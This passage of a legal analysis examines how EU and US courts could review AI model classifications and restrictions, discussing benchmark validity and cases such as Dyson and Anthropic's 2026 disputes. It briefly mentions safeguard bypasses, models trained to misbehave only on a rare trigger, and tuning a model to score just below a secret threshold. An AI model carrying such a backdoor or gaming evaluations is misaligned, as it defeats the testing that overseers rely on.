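The Code also requires testers to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the attackers they are worried about could, and suggests that at least 20 working days is suitable for most evaluations. Providers must normally bring in independent evaluators too. An American agency could survive arbitrary-and-capricious review with much less. But the Code does not explicitly require construct validity. A hacking test could be free of leaks, run the same way everywhere and roughly predict success against real networks, yet still mostly measure general ability rather than hacking skill.

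Formally, a provider that wants to leave the category can use weaker tests than one that accepts being in it. In practice, the AI Office would probably judge a rebuttal by the Code. A provider would be wise to meet the Code's standards anyway, because the Commission would then have to explain what was wrong with the evidence. The Code contains a template for the comparison. A provider can skip some work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on every relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible error or an increase that adds no material risk. The provider must also leave a wide safety margin for uncertainty. A rebuttal that offered only a low average score would not meet these requirements.

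### What judges check

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the General Court to annul an EU decision addressed to it. The company has two months to file, plus ten days for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

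When a model crosses the computation threshold, the Act classifies it automatically, so the provider has no decision to challenge. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments against the classification, the provider can challenge that rejection in court. Suing does not suspend the Commission's decision unless the court orders a suspension, so the provider would normally have to comply in the meantime.

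On complex technical questions, EU judges look only for a "manifest error of assessment", a misuse of power or a clear excess of discretion. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) shows how much latitude this gives EU institutions. In 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, the only producer, sued.

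Pfizer lost. The court said that a ban could not rest on a purely hypothetical risk, but that the authorities did not have to wait for conclusive proof. They could also depart from their scientists' advice if they explained why, with reasons of at least the same scientific standard. That condition would help an AI provider if independent evaluators appointed by the Commission found its model unremarkable and the Commission designated it anyway, because a general appeal to precaution would not be enough to justify departing from the evaluators' findings.

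*Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005) is a better case for challengers. Tetra Laval, which owns the carton maker Tetra Pak, had bought Sidel, a French maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission prohibited the merger because it predicted that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to take over the market for bottling machines. The General Court annulled the prohibition, partly because the Commission had forecast more growth in plastic packaging for milk than its evidence supported. The Court of Justice upheld that ruling and said that judges must check that evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", that it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and that it can support the conclusions the Commission drew from it.

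The last of these checks is close to Kane's idea of a validity argument. If the Commission designated a model because it scored 62% on the hacking tasks, a court applying *Tetra Laval* could ask whether 12 of the answers had leaked, whether the Commission had left out trials against defended networks, and whether the score supported the conclusion. The Court of Justice also said that the quality of the evidence matters especially when a prediction depends on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect. In *Baltimore Gas*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court treated uncertain scientific predictions as a reason for more deference. The two rulings may differ less than they seem to, because *Tetra Laval* was a merger case in which the Commission had to prove its prediction. *Tetra Laval* should apply fairly well to a designation under Annex XIII, but less well to a rejected rebuttal, where the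 provider has the burden of proof.

The experts' qualifications can matter too. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, and the Commission refused because it thought a European one was equivalent. The Court of Justice held the decision invalid, partly because the experts the Commission had relied on lacked the necessary technical knowledge. The Commission must examine every relevant aspect of a case carefully and impartially, and it can't do that by relying on people who don't understand the equipment.

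### Dyson and the empty dust container

The dispute between Dyson and the Commission lasted more than ten years and, unlike any of those cases, depended on whether a test reflected real use.

From September 2014, every vacuum cleaner sold in the EU had to carry a label showing its energy efficiency. A 2013 delegated regulation required manufacturers to test their machines with an empty dust container. Dyson, whose bagless machines spin the dust out of the air, complained that this test put its products at a disadvantage against machines with bags (General Court of the European Union, 2015). A bag can clog as it fills, so a bagged machine may perform worse in a home than in the laboratory.

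The General Court dismissed the case in November 2015. A technical standard for testing with a loaded container already existed, but laboratories had not run the comparative trials needed to show that they would all get the same result. The judges saw no manifest error in choosing a repeatable test over a more realistic one. That decision was reasonable under ordinary principles of deference.

Dyson appealed, and in May 2017 the Court of Justice set aside the ruling and sent the case back to the General Court, as Agence Europe's *Court of Justice asks General Court to re-examine Dyson case* reported. The energy-labelling directive required labels to tell consumers how much energy a product consumes "during use". The Court of Justice treated this requirement as an essential element of the directive, so the Commission had no power to change it through a delegated act. The Commission had to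 measure performance in conditions as close as possible to actual use, with some dust in the container, as long as the results were scientifically valid and accurate.

At the second hearing, in *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union treated realistic conditions and scientific validity as separate requirements. The Commission's test used an empty container, so it failed the first requirement and the court did not need to decide the second. The judges wrote that "that finding is sufficient" to conclude that the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the directive, as quoted by Courthouse News. They annulled the whole regulation, not just the test.

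The successful challenge to the flawed test left the public with no test for years, as happened with the crash dummy in *Chrysler*. Consumers did not get a better label, and vacuum cleaners were still exempt when the EU introduced new energy labels for other appliances in 2021.

Dyson did not get any money either. In 2019 it claimed €176 million for lost sales, according to City AM's *Dyson hits back at EU Court for ‘bad regulation’*. To win damages from an EU institution, a company must prove a "sufficiently serious" breach of the law, which is much harder than proving that a measure was unlawful. In 2021 the General Court found that the Commission had acted with "ordinary care and diligence", given the doubts about whether tests with dust were reproducible. Dyson denied that there was any such doubt, but it lost its final appeal in January 2024. The Commission had no discretion to ignore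 the directive, but Agence Europe's *Dyson's claim for damages definitively dismissed* explains that a breach of such a rule is not automatically serious enough for compensation. An AI provider that lost six months of sales to an unlawful classification would probably be refused damages too if the Commission had made an understandable mistake about a difficult test.

The 2018 ruling is often more useful as a guide to framing a claim than as a precedent on measurement. Dyson lost when the judges treated the choice of test as a technical matter and won when they treated it as a question about what the directive meant. The AI Act's text gives a provider less support for a similar argument. Article 51 requires "appropriate" tools and methodologies. The phrase "strong predictors" appears only in the preamble, which helps judges interpret the articles but creates no duty by itself. A provider could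 reasonably argue that a test on undefended computers is not "appropriate" for judging danger to defended ones, but a court could easily reply that the word leaves the choice to the Commission.

Realistic testing could also hurt the provider. In *Dyson*, testing with dust in the container would have lowered the ratings of Dyson's competitors, but giving an AI model the tools, time and repeated attempts that a real attacker would use raises its score. If a provider based its rebuttal on a quick test without any tools, the Commission could cite *Dyson* against it.

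### Disputes over numerical thresholds

The AI Act's presumption closely follows one in the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", the companies that control important online platforms. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if, among other things, it is worth at least €75 billion and its platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company, too, can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception.

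TikTok's owner, ByteDance, met the thresholds but argued in *ByteDance v Commission* (2024) that most of its value came from its business in China, that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram, and that people who used TikTok also used its rivals. The General Court dismissed the case eight months after ByteDance brought it. It thought that ByteDance's worldwide value showed its financial strength, and that TikTok had grown too fast and held too much of young people's attention to count as a mere challenger. The judges found some errors in the Commission's analysis but held that these did not change the outcome. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice.

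The ruling is most useful for AI on the standard of proof. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, and the court read this as a demanding test. The Commission's AI guidelines use almost the same phrase, but it does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act, so a provider could argue that the Commission has raised the standard without authority from the legislature. The Commission would answer that the AI Act requires the provider to "demonstrate" that its model is an exception, which is, if anything, harder than calling a presumption into question. The Commission's argument seems stronger, though the question is unsettled.

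Rebuttals sometimes succeed. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways between businesses and their customers, although all three met the thresholds. Those companies could point to how a particular service worked, much as the gas-plant companies pointed to their unusual waste. An AI provider would do best with a similar argument, for example that its model used a great deal of computation to learn hundreds of languages but is weak at reasoning in all of them.

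*Zalando v Commission* (2025) concerned how to count users under the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. More than 83 million people a month visited the fashion retailer Zalando, but it sells its own goods as well as those of outside sellers, and only the outside sellers' business counts as a platform. Zalando estimated from its sales that about 31 million people had seen those sellers' offers. The General Court let the Commission count all 83 million because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen the offers. Zalando said it would appeal.

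A provider could easily end up in Zalando's position. Suppose it used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in total and says that 0.3 × 10²⁵ went on failed experiments that should not count. Good logs would let it show a figure of 0.9 × 10²⁵ and stay below the threshold, but if it can only roughly estimate the share, it risks having the whole amount counted. A provider that thinks some benchmark tasks are unfair but can't identify them faces the same problem.

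Meta and TikTok won their challenges a week later, in September 2025, when the General Court annulled their supervisory fees. The Commission charges large platforms these fees to cover the cost of supervising them, and it worked out each company's share from its number of users. The court held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act rather than in the individual decisions on each company's fee. The court did not decide that the method was inaccurate. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the error.

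These rulings may be the most helpful of the group for an AI provider. Article 51 requires the Commission to add benchmarks through delegated acts. If, in a decision about one company, the Commission announced that any model scoring at least 60% on a hacking test had high-impact capabilities, the provider could argue that this was a general rule and belonged in a delegated act. The Commission would reply that Annex XIII already lists benchmarks and that it had only weighed one of them with the other criteria. That reply would be convincing if the decision actually discussed the other criteria, but much less so if the Commission then applied the same 60% threshold to the next model. Even if the provider won, its model might stay classified for a time, since the court could leave the decision in force while the Commission wrote its delegated act.

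No AI provider appears to have challenged a classification or designation in court. Providers may have sent the Commission arguments that it has not made public, so the absence of lawsuits does not prove that every provider has accepted its status.

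## Which US decisions about AI models courts can review

A provider that disagrees with the European Commission receives a written decision that it can challenge in the EU courts. American developers may have no comparable decision to challenge. In 2026 the US government restricted AI models and their makers through a voluntary framework, an unpublished directive and two social-media posts. In each case a judge would have to decide whether there was anything to review before considering whether a score was valid.

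### Before a judge looks at the score

Apart from standing, which depends on who sues, review under the *State Farm* standard has four requirements. An agency must have taken the action, the action must be final, no statute may exempt it, and there must be a record that the judge can see.

The Supreme Court ruled in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an agency action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. In that case, the Fish and Wildlife Service had advised the agency running an irrigation project to keep enough water in two reservoirs to protect endangered fish. Although this was formally only advice, the Court held that it was final because it changed the terms on which the other agency could lawfully operate the project.

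Courts cannot review government advice merely because it persuades people. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency published a report classifying second-hand smoke as a cause of cancer. Tobacco companies sued, and a trial judge in North Carolina found serious faults in the science. The Fourth Circuit threw out his ruling in *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002) because the report imposed no duties on anyone, even though it had inspired smoking bans. If the government only published a CAISI evaluation, courts probably could not review it for the same reason, even if the developer lost half its customers as a result.

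In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Massachusetts had lost a seat in Congress because of how the Commerce Department allocated federal employees serving abroad among the states. The Court held that the department's count was not final, since the President sent the figures to Congress and could have changed them first. If a President personally banned a model because of its score, the developer could not sue him under the Act, but it could still bring constitutional claims and sue the agencies that carried out the ban.

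Congress can also exempt a whole field from review, as it has with export controls. Even without an express exemption, courts will not review a decision if the law gives them no standard to judge it by.

Even if a court can review the decision, it still needs a record. Judges can read classified evidence privately, so classification does not completely prevent review. But a document stating only that a model crossed a secret threshold would not show how the agency reached its conclusion.

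### The "covered frontier model"

Executive Order 14409 does poorly on most of these conditions because its benchmarks are classified and its framework for early government access is voluntary. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's suit to obtain the framework, the order never defines "covered frontier model", and the government has not named a statute that authorises the review of models.

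Suppose the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) tells the developer in the running example that its model completed 62% of a classified set of hacking tasks and is therefore "covered". The government would argue that this has no legal effect, because the developer can decline to join the framework and release its model without giving the government early access. It would also argue that a judge has no standard for reviewing the determination, because no statute defines a covered model. It would add that the tasks are secret and that a President may ask his own officials which models worry them.

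*Franklin* would help the government less, because the order assigns the determination to the NSA Director, who heads part of an agency, not to the President. *Franklin* might matter if the unpublished framework gave the White House the final decision, but a developer outside the framework cannot check whether it does.

The developer would cite *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016). A company wanted to dig peat in Minnesota, and the Army Corps of Engineers determined that the land contained federally protected waters. The determination did not order the company to do anything, but the Supreme Court held that it was final, partly because the opposite finding would have shielded the company from government enforcement for five years. A finding that a model is not covered might give its developer similar assurance. However, the peat company faced heavy penalties under the Clean Water Act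 if it guessed wrong, while no known law penalises a developer for releasing a covered model, which weakens the comparison.

A better argument is that the framework is not voluntary in practice. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced one leading developer to suspend its two most advanced models. Protect Democracy also alleges, on information and belief, that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit distribution of its newest models to partners the government had vetted. A developer that has watched this happen may not feel free to refuse. Courts are supposed to take a "pragmatic" view of finality, and in August a federal judge relied partly on an implicit threat when she held that a cabinet secretary's social-media post was final agency action. But that post gave an explicit order, and general nervousness about what an agency might do is much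 harder to prove.

The determination is probably not reviewable at present. That would change if somebody attached a consequence to it. For example, if a federal department refused to buy any covered model whose developer had not given the government early access, the refusal could be final action. Section 704 of the Administrative Procedure Act would then let the court also review the earlier steps, including the 62% test result. The developer could then ask whether any test answers had leaked, though perhaps a year after the test.

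### The suit for the framework

A request under the Freedom of Information Act can avoid some of these obstacles because it requires no final action. On August 3, 2026, a White House official acknowledged that the finished framework was unclassified, but told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Four days later, Protect Democracy requested records of the framework's text, participants and legal basis from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

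Protect Democracy asked for fast treatment because developers release new models every few weeks or months. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days, and the Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not answer in time. The group sued on September 1 and asked the court to order disclosure by the end of the month. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but it did not end the dispute over key documents. Public reports do not mention any ruling on whether officials must produce them.

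In this kind of suit, the government has to justify withholding each document. It can't rely on the exemption for classified information if the framework is unclassified, but it could argue that the documents reveal companies' commercial secrets or confidential advice within the executive branch. The argument about confidential advice is stronger for drafts and memoranda than for a finished framework that officials already apply.

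Protect Democracy has not asked for the classified benchmarks or the threshold, so the test itself would stay secret even if the group got everything it asked for. Getting the text might still help a developer establish finality. If the text says that a company that refuses to take part loses access to some government programme, the government will struggle to argue that a determination has no consequences.

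### Eighteen days in June

On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive about the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and gave the company ninety minutes to comply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the directive covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including those living in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

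The government did not publish the directive or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards against misuse. The company replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models had them too. The government first let a limited group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or saying how it chose them. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

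According to Just Security, the most likely legal basis for the directive is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent letters to this effect to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters usually concern particular customers, whereas this directive covered most of the world's population.

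Anthropic's reply raised the question of whether Fable 5 is easier to misuse than rival models, which tests could answer. Suppose a bypass worked on Fable 5 in 30 of 100 attempts and on a rival's model in 28 of 100. The difference of two percentage points has a standard error of about 6.4 points, so the test gives no reason to think that Fable 5 is easier to misuse. An ordinary agency would have to explain why it had restricted only one of the two models. It might have a good reason, such as that Fable 5 could do more harm once someone bypassed its safeguards.

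A developer can't bring an arbitrary-and-capricious claim against an export directive that the Commerce Department issues under the Export Control Reform Act, even if the test behind the directive is poor. The Act exempts the functions it creates from the judicial-review sections of the Administrative Procedure Act.

Courts can hear constitutional claims even when a statute rules out ordinary review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Central Intelligence Agency had dismissed an employee after he told it that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that the statute left the dismissal to the director's discretion and ruled out ordinary review, but it allowed his constitutional claims to proceed because Congress had not clearly barred them. An AI developer could similarly claim that an export directive punished it for its opinions, or that ninety minutes' notice denied it due process. The government's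 best answer to the due process claim would be that it faced an emergency, in which officials can act first and hear objections later.

A developer could also claim that the directive restricted speech. Daniel Bernstein won such a case over export controls on encryption software in the Ninth Circuit in 1999. The court withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Whether a model's answers count as its developer's speech remains unsettled.

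A challenger can still make the narrow claim that the department did something the statute plainly does not allow. The D.C. Circuit accepted a claim of this kind in *Dart v. United States* (1988), even though the export law at the time barred courts from reviewing the official's decision. The official had reversed an administrative judge's ruling when the law let him only affirm, modify or vacate it. Anthropic might have argued that a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction does not cover every foreigner's use of a general-purpose model. The department could have replied that a model without working safeguards might help somebody build such a weapon. The department would probably have won, since the Supreme Court in 2025 called this type of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

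No court appears to have ruled on the directive before the government withdrew it. Eighteen days is very little time for litigation. In its other dispute with the government that year, Anthropic needed 17 days to get even a preliminary injunction. A suit now might be moot, but under *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government can't end a case by stopping what it was doing unless it shows that it is not likely to do it again.

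### The four-page memorandum

That dispute began over a contract. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3.

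Anthropic sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in San Francisco, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for it on most of its claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she held that Hegseth's ban on contractors was final, even though he had announced it in a post, because it came from the head of the department, took effect immediately and required compliance. The government's lawyers asked her to assume that he could not have meant it, because he had no power to issue it. She answered that review would have no purpose if an agency could escape it by exceeding its authority.

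She also sorted the agencies that had followed the President's post by whether their actions were final. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told staff that using the model was "strictly prohibited", which she counted as final. The Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access "until further guidance", which she did not. In all, eight civilian agencies had taken final action and five had not. She rejected the separate claim that the President had exceeded his own powers, but this did not protect the agencies that had carried out his instruction.

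The government's entire rationale for the designation was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The record contained no explanation of how this could happen. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it, and that the department runs its own tests on each replacement. The government did not contest this. In a declaration on March 17, Michael repeated the claim about interference during operations, but a week later he wrote only about the risks of updates. By the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

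The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The department's only remaining justification was that it had lost trust in the company, largely because of Anthropic's public conduct.

The designation was made under section 3252 of title 10, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Judge Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. The department had also skipped steps that the law and its own regulations require. The official whose office should have assessed the risk had not done so, and the notices to Congress did not discuss less drastic measures. Hegseth had simply asserted that none were available.

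She held the designation arbitrary and capricious for several reasons:

- the department's explanation was implausible and contrary to its own evidence;
- it had apparently not considered gentler options;
- its account of the danger kept changing;
- Michael wrote his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Courts normally ignore evidence outside the administrative record, but Judge Lin admitted the email because it suggested the official reasons were a pretext. She said she would have reached the same conclusion without it.

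Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The ruling was also based on the thin record behind the government's action. Even an excellent test would not have cured the retaliation or the unfair process. Nobody disputed an evaluation score, so the ruling is not a precedent on whether such scores are valid.

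The case bears on how an agency should use tests. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version of Claude on realistic prompts before approving it, yet the department never explained in the record why these tests would miss sabotage. One plausible explanation is that a developer can train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare trigger, which testers may never supply. But that danger applies to every company's models, so it could not explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

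Judge Lin also let Anthropic explain its technology through a declaration from one of its executives, although the department did not have the declaration when it made its decision. The record contained nothing on the subject, and Anthropic had not known the reasons for the designation until it sued. A developer restricted without warning could ask for the same exception, but one that had months to comment on a proposed rule probably could not.

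### The opposite result in Washington

Hegseth had also used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that Act has 60 days to challenge the exclusion and must go directly to the D.C. Circuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department reconsidered in June and kept the designation.

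On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that using Claude posed a national-security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department had based its reasons largely on an under secretary's memorandum, apparently the same one Judge Lin had found unpersuasive.

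| | San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply-chain Act |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive needed? | Yes | No, over a dissent |
| View of the evidence | Thin and contradictory | "Ample support" |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The wording of the two laws partly explains the difference. The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. The majority thought neither word implied bad intent. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, writes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On the majority's reading, a supplier that openly enforces a limit in its contract can be a supply-chain risk. Judge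 Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception.

Her reading seems more natural because the same sentence of the Act mentions sabotage and malicious functions. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different meaning. But if the majority is right about the statute, the department needed very little technical evidence, because Anthropic had openly stated the restrictions it meant to keep.

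Deference also played a part, as the majority said that national security assessments call for more of it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Lin had seen the same opacity as a reason to doubt the designation, because every advanced model shares it.

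Neither dispute is over. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government appealed the preliminary injunction in April, and both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August order. For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation, but the department can still exclude Claude under the 2018 Act.

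### Secrecy and deference

The government has good reasons to keep the tasks in some tests secret. The threshold is also sensitive, because a company that knew it might tune a model to score just below it. A month of written comments may also be too long to wait before restricting a model that can help someone attack a hospital.

There is also a respectable case for deference. Judges see one dispute at a time and can't run the tests themselves, and voters can't remove them if they wrongly release a dangerous model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That concern is fair when the company is a military supplier, but it applies less when the government wants to stop a company selling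 to the public, because the military's freedom to choose its own equipment is not at stake.

These reasons justify hiding the tasks, but not everything. In August the D.C. Circuit considered the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". According to Judge Lin's order, the court held that unless there is a real emergency, the government must tell a company about such a label in advance, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing. The court left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, so the government did not have to choose between a fair hearing and national security.

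An agency with a classified benchmark could similarly tell the developer how many tasks the model attempted, how much its score varied between runs, how the agency searched for leaked answers and why it chose 60%, without revealing any of the tasks. The judge could read the rest privately, as the 2018 Act allows. This would still be weaker than an open challenge, because a judge reading alone is unlikely to notice that 12 solutions were on the internet before training.

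Under section 3252, if the Secretary limits disclosure of a designation, no federal court may review action taken "under such authority". An article in Lawfare argues that the phrase may protect only the decision to limit disclosure, and not the designation. The provision did not shield the department in the San Francisco case, where it had filed its whole record publicly. If a court read the phrase to cover the designation too, a department could avoid most scrutiny of its evidence by withholding it.

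Government lawyers may learn from the two Anthropic cases to avoid specific technical claims. The department's claim about backdoor access was checkable, and it failed. Its broader claim, that Claude was unpredictable and its maker uncooperative, was much harder to disprove, and it prevailed in the D.C. Circuit. A score of 62% is also checkable, so an official who expects to be sued may find it safer to call a model dangerous without giving the number. Judge Lin's ruling is the main reason to hesitate, since a less deferential court will ask what else is in the record.

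## Who would sue, and on what legal ground

A judge looks at that record only if somebody sues. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have asked an American court to decide whether an AI evaluation score is good enough to support a government restriction. Anthropic's two cases concerned a designation that wasn't based on a score, and Protect Democracy sued only for documents. However, bereaved parents, nine states and four nonprofits have sued AI developers, and the developers' own tests are part of the evidence in some of those cases.

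### Standing to sue an agency

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the plaintiff's interest must also be arguably among those the relevant statute protects. Six kinds of plaintiff might try to challenge the 60% rule or a decision under it, and all would argue that the agency acted arbitrarily and capriciously.

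| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Evidence it would attack | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted developer | Lost sales | Its model's score, or the cut-off | The decision may be exempt from review |
| That developer's resellers and suppliers | Lost business | The same | The statute may not protect their interests |
| Rival of a developer the agency cleared | Customers lost to the cleared model | A test too brief to show what the model can do | Linking the lost sales to the clearance |
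| Trade association | Its members' losses | The rule as a whole | Members may disagree |
| State | Attacks on its own hospitals and networks | A clearance, or a cut-off set too high | The harm may never happen |
| Nonprofit | Harm to its members | The same | The harm is uncertain and hard to count |

A developer restricted by an AI threshold has little trouble establishing standing. The Supreme Court has said that a regulation requiring or forbidding some action by the plaintiff "almost invariably" causes the kind of injury needed for standing.

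Companies that do business with the developer can often sue too, under two decisions the Supreme Court issued on the same day in June 2025. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the EPA's approval of California rules that made car makers sell more electric vehicles. The D.C. Circuit had dismissed the case because the producers had not shown that car makers would change their plans if the rules disappeared. The Supreme Court reversed, 7–2. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, asked why the EPA and California were defending the rules if striking them down would change nothing. A company that rents out computing power could similarly argue that a restriction on a popular model reduces its sales.

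The other case, *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025), involved e-cigarettes. A manufacturer needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to sell a new e-cigarette, and "any person adversely affected" by a refusal can go to an appeals court. The Supreme Court held, again by seven to two, that this phrase covers shops that would have sold the product. The ruling also let Reynolds, a North Carolina company, pursue its case in the Fifth Circuit, where its fellow plaintiffs were based and where judges had been more sympathetic to e-cigarette makers. If an AI statute used similar words, a San Francisco developer could join a Texas reseller and sue in the Fifth Circuit.

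A rival developer could sue over lost sales. Suppose it holds back its own model because the model scored 61%, and the agency then clears a competitor's model that scored 58% in a two-hour trial. Courts have long accepted sales lost to a newly authorised competitor as an injury. The rival would argue that a longer trial would have raised the competitor's score above the threshold. It would still have to persuade the judge that a public-safety statute was meant to protect companies like itself, but courts apply this test fairly leniently.

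A trade association can sue for its members if at least one member could have sued alone, the case relates to the association's purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. Because of the last condition, an association is better suited to challenging the 60% cut-off than to challenging the score of one member's model, since a challenge to the score would require that member's transcripts.

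### Why people who want stricter rules struggle

*FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) shows how much harder it is to sue over a rule that regulates someone else. Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its conditions for the abortion drug mifepristone. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, but argued that they might have to treat women who suffered complications, against their consciences and at a cost to their practices. All nine justices found this too speculative, and noted that federal law already let doctors refuse on grounds of conscience. The associations also cited the money they had spent studying and publicising the drug's risks, but the Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing".

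A nonprofit that thinks the 60% cut-off should be 50% would therefore lose if its only injury was the cost of researching AI risk. It would need members who are likely to suffer harm, and some federal judges want to see numbers. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. If the exemptions gave each person an extra 1-in-200,000 chance of skin cancer, a group with half a million members could expect

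500,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5 extra cases

The D.C. Circuit accepted a calculation of this kind as proof of standing, although the group then lost on the merits.

Public Citizen, a consumer group, failed a similar test in the same court. It argued that NHTSA's standard for tyre-pressure warnings was too weak and would expose its members to more accidents. In 2007 Kavanaugh, then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, asked for evidence of a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm with that increase taken into account. The court dismissed the claim the next year because Public Citizen's statistics did not provide that evidence.

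For AI, the calculation would have to estimate how many more attacks would succeed with a cut-off of 60% than with a cut-off of 50%. The nonprofit can't get that figure from the benchmark, since its complaint is that nobody has connected the benchmark to real attacks. This gap in the evidence weakens the agency's decision, but it would probably also prevent the nonprofit from suing.

A state might do better because it runs its own hospitals and computer networks. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state challenge the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases, partly because rising seas threatened land the state owned. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), it ruled that two states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more migrants, even though the existing policy cost them money. Clearing a model is a decision about a product rather than a choice not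 to prosecute somebody, which helps a state distinguish its case from *Texas*. A state whose hospital had already suffered an attack by a cleared model would have a much better case than one that only feared an attack.

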